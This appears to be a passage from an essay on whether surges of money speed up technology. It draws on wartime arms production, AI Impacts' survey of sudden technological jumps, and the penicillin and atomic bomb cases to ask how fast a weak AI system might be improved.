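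Grace said she had looked at one example and had only checked the charts. A check this quick could easily miss a real effect. Suppose the cost of a technology normally falls by 10 per cent a year, and a surge makes it fall by 15 per cent a year for three years. The cost ends up only 16 per cent lower than it would have been. On a logarithmic chart that covers a hundredfold fall, that is about 4 per cent of the chart's height. Research may also take a decade to affect products, and public research budgets don't include company spending.

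Charts of research funding also leave out what customers spend. Solar panels became about 97 per cent cheaper between 1980 and 2012. *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) attributes about 60 per cent of that fall to policies that enlarged the market, such as subsidies for people who installed panels, and most of that effort would not appear in such a chart.

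### Arms production in the Second World War

When companies make more of a product and its cost falls, it is hard to tell whether practice lowered the cost or the lower cost attracted buyers. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, avoided much of this problem by studying American arms production during the Second World War. The government ordered what its armies needed, with much less regard for price than usual, and defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942.

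Wartime orders also rose and fell abruptly, which helps to separate the effect of experience from that of time. Ford's production of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then fell sharply, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. The researchers' basic model is:

cost of one unit = c × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

- Z is the number of units made so far, which stands for experience.
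- b is how strongly experience lowers the cost.
- a is the rate at which the cost falls each month for reasons unrelated to experience with that product.
- t is the time in months, and c is a constant.

Lafond and colleagues fitted this model to three sets of data. The middle column below follows from their estimates of b.

| What they measured | Fall in cost when experience doubles | Share of the total fall due to time |
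|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the army | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time mattered about equally, which implies that roughly half of the fall in costs would have come without the extra production. But costs would not have fallen by that much in peacetime. In the labour data, time alone cut the labour per unit by nearly a quarter a year, far faster than factories normally improve. Wartime research and new machinery, which were also part of the surge, probably explain some of this. The researchers had no monthly figures for research spending on each product, so they couldn't separate its effect.

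The results also varied greatly between products. Prices rose in the branch that bought clothing and other common goods, which manufacturers had long been making. The study mainly measured how cheaply factories could make a fixed design. The closest parallel in AI is the falling price of a given level of ability, from which we can infer little about how fast a weak system would become a strong one.

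### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in technology more generally. Its researchers collected likely examples from their own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions. Discover reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for these suggestions. They measured how many years ahead of the previous trend each advance was. For example, if a measure stands at 600 and rises by two a year, it should reach 610 after five years. If it reaches 800 instead, it has made 100 years of progress in five and is 95 years ahead.

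AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) covers 38 trends and reports 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of which were equal to at least a hundred years. Many of the trends before the jumps were too irregular for a jump to mean much. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that was clearly outside the previous trend.

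Those ten events had various causes. Aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners almost from the start but couldn't fly far enough to compete with them. When one crossed the Atlantic nonstop in 1919, it was four times as fast as the fastest liner. Long-range missiles passed a similar threshold in 1957. The atomic bomb used a new source of energy, and a new class of materials raised the temperature at which superconductors work. People set other records because they wanted something extreme. The *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, ran at a loss for years. Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high in the First World War, mainly to frighten Parisians.

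Grace mentions a sharp rise in research spending only for the bomb, so surges of money don't seem to be the usual cause of sudden jumps. Even a successful surge may not cause one. Penicillin, for example, produced no jump in the American death rate from syphilis, one of the diseases it treats, because doctors already had an effective though very unpleasant drug. A jump may still signal faster progress to come. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these at least one sharp change coincided with a jump, though Grace warns that this was a quick observation.

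AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its survey can't show how common jumps are in general. AI Impacts found them mostly in features such as the size of a ship, and much less often in measures of how well a product does its main job. Neither of the survey's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a jump equal to ten or more years of progress.

### Failures that people forget

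Historical examples also make surges look more effective than they are, because failures are more likely to be forgotten than successes such as the atomic bomb. Swann (2009), in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*, observes that almost all histories of penicillin neglect the attempt to make it artificially. The same has happened to the nuclear-powered aircraft. The United States spent about $1 billion on it between 1946 and 1961, but no plane ever flew on nuclear power.

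Funders also favour projects that are already close to success. Suppose thirty of a hundred projects are nearly ready and have an 80 per cent chance of succeeding within five years, while the other seventy have a 5 per cent chance. Funders can't tell them apart perfectly, but fifteen of the twenty projects they support are nearly ready. About 61 per cent of the funded projects will succeed, compared with 19 per cent of the rest, even if the money makes no difference.

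Economists can reduce this bias by studying money that arrived for unrelated reasons, as the wartime orders mostly did. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat (2019) compared research areas of similar merit that received different amounts of money because of quirks in how the US National Institutes of Health ranks grant applications. An extra $10 million led companies to file between two and three more patents, though most patents never lead to a drug.

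### What the fast cases had in common

In all three fast cases, researchers had good evidence before most of the money arrived that their approach would work. Much of the remaining work was testing and production, which governments prioritized and were willing to waste money on. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, caution against assuming that wartime methods would work as well in other settings.

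| | Evidence at the start | Time needed to test an improvement | Main work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin from mould | It cured mice and some patients | Days | Raising yields and output |
| Atomic bomb | Calculations, then a working reactor | Weeks to years | Producing the material |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Work on related viruses | Months | Trials and manufacture |
| Fusion power | The sun and hydrogen bombs | Years to decades | Controlling the hot gas |
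| Cancer | Drugs that worked on a few types | Years | Understanding the disease |

A weak AI system would have some of the advantages of the fast cases. Like penicillin in 1941, it would already work to some extent, and developers could test most changes within days or weeks. They could also copy an improved system at almost no cost, whereas drug companies had to grow every dose of penicillin. But governments would not normally secure scarce chips for a developer.

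The last column matters most, and a weak system could belong to either group there. If it is weak because its developers could afford only a small training run, they are much like the penicillin makers and mainly need to scale up. If it is weak because nobody knows how to give it good judgement, they are more like cancer researchers in 1971. Success at easy tasks wouldn't show which is true, just as curing mice didn't show whether chemists could make penicillin without mould.

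A small trial can help tell them apart. George Merck, who ran one of the largest American drug companies, doubted in 1941 that anyone could make enough penicillin with the methods then available. At a meeting that December he heard about the results with corn-steep liquor and said if his own laboratories could confirm them, the industry would produce the drug. AI developers can do something similar by training a system with ten times the compute and checking whether it makes fewer of the mistakes that keep it from being useful.
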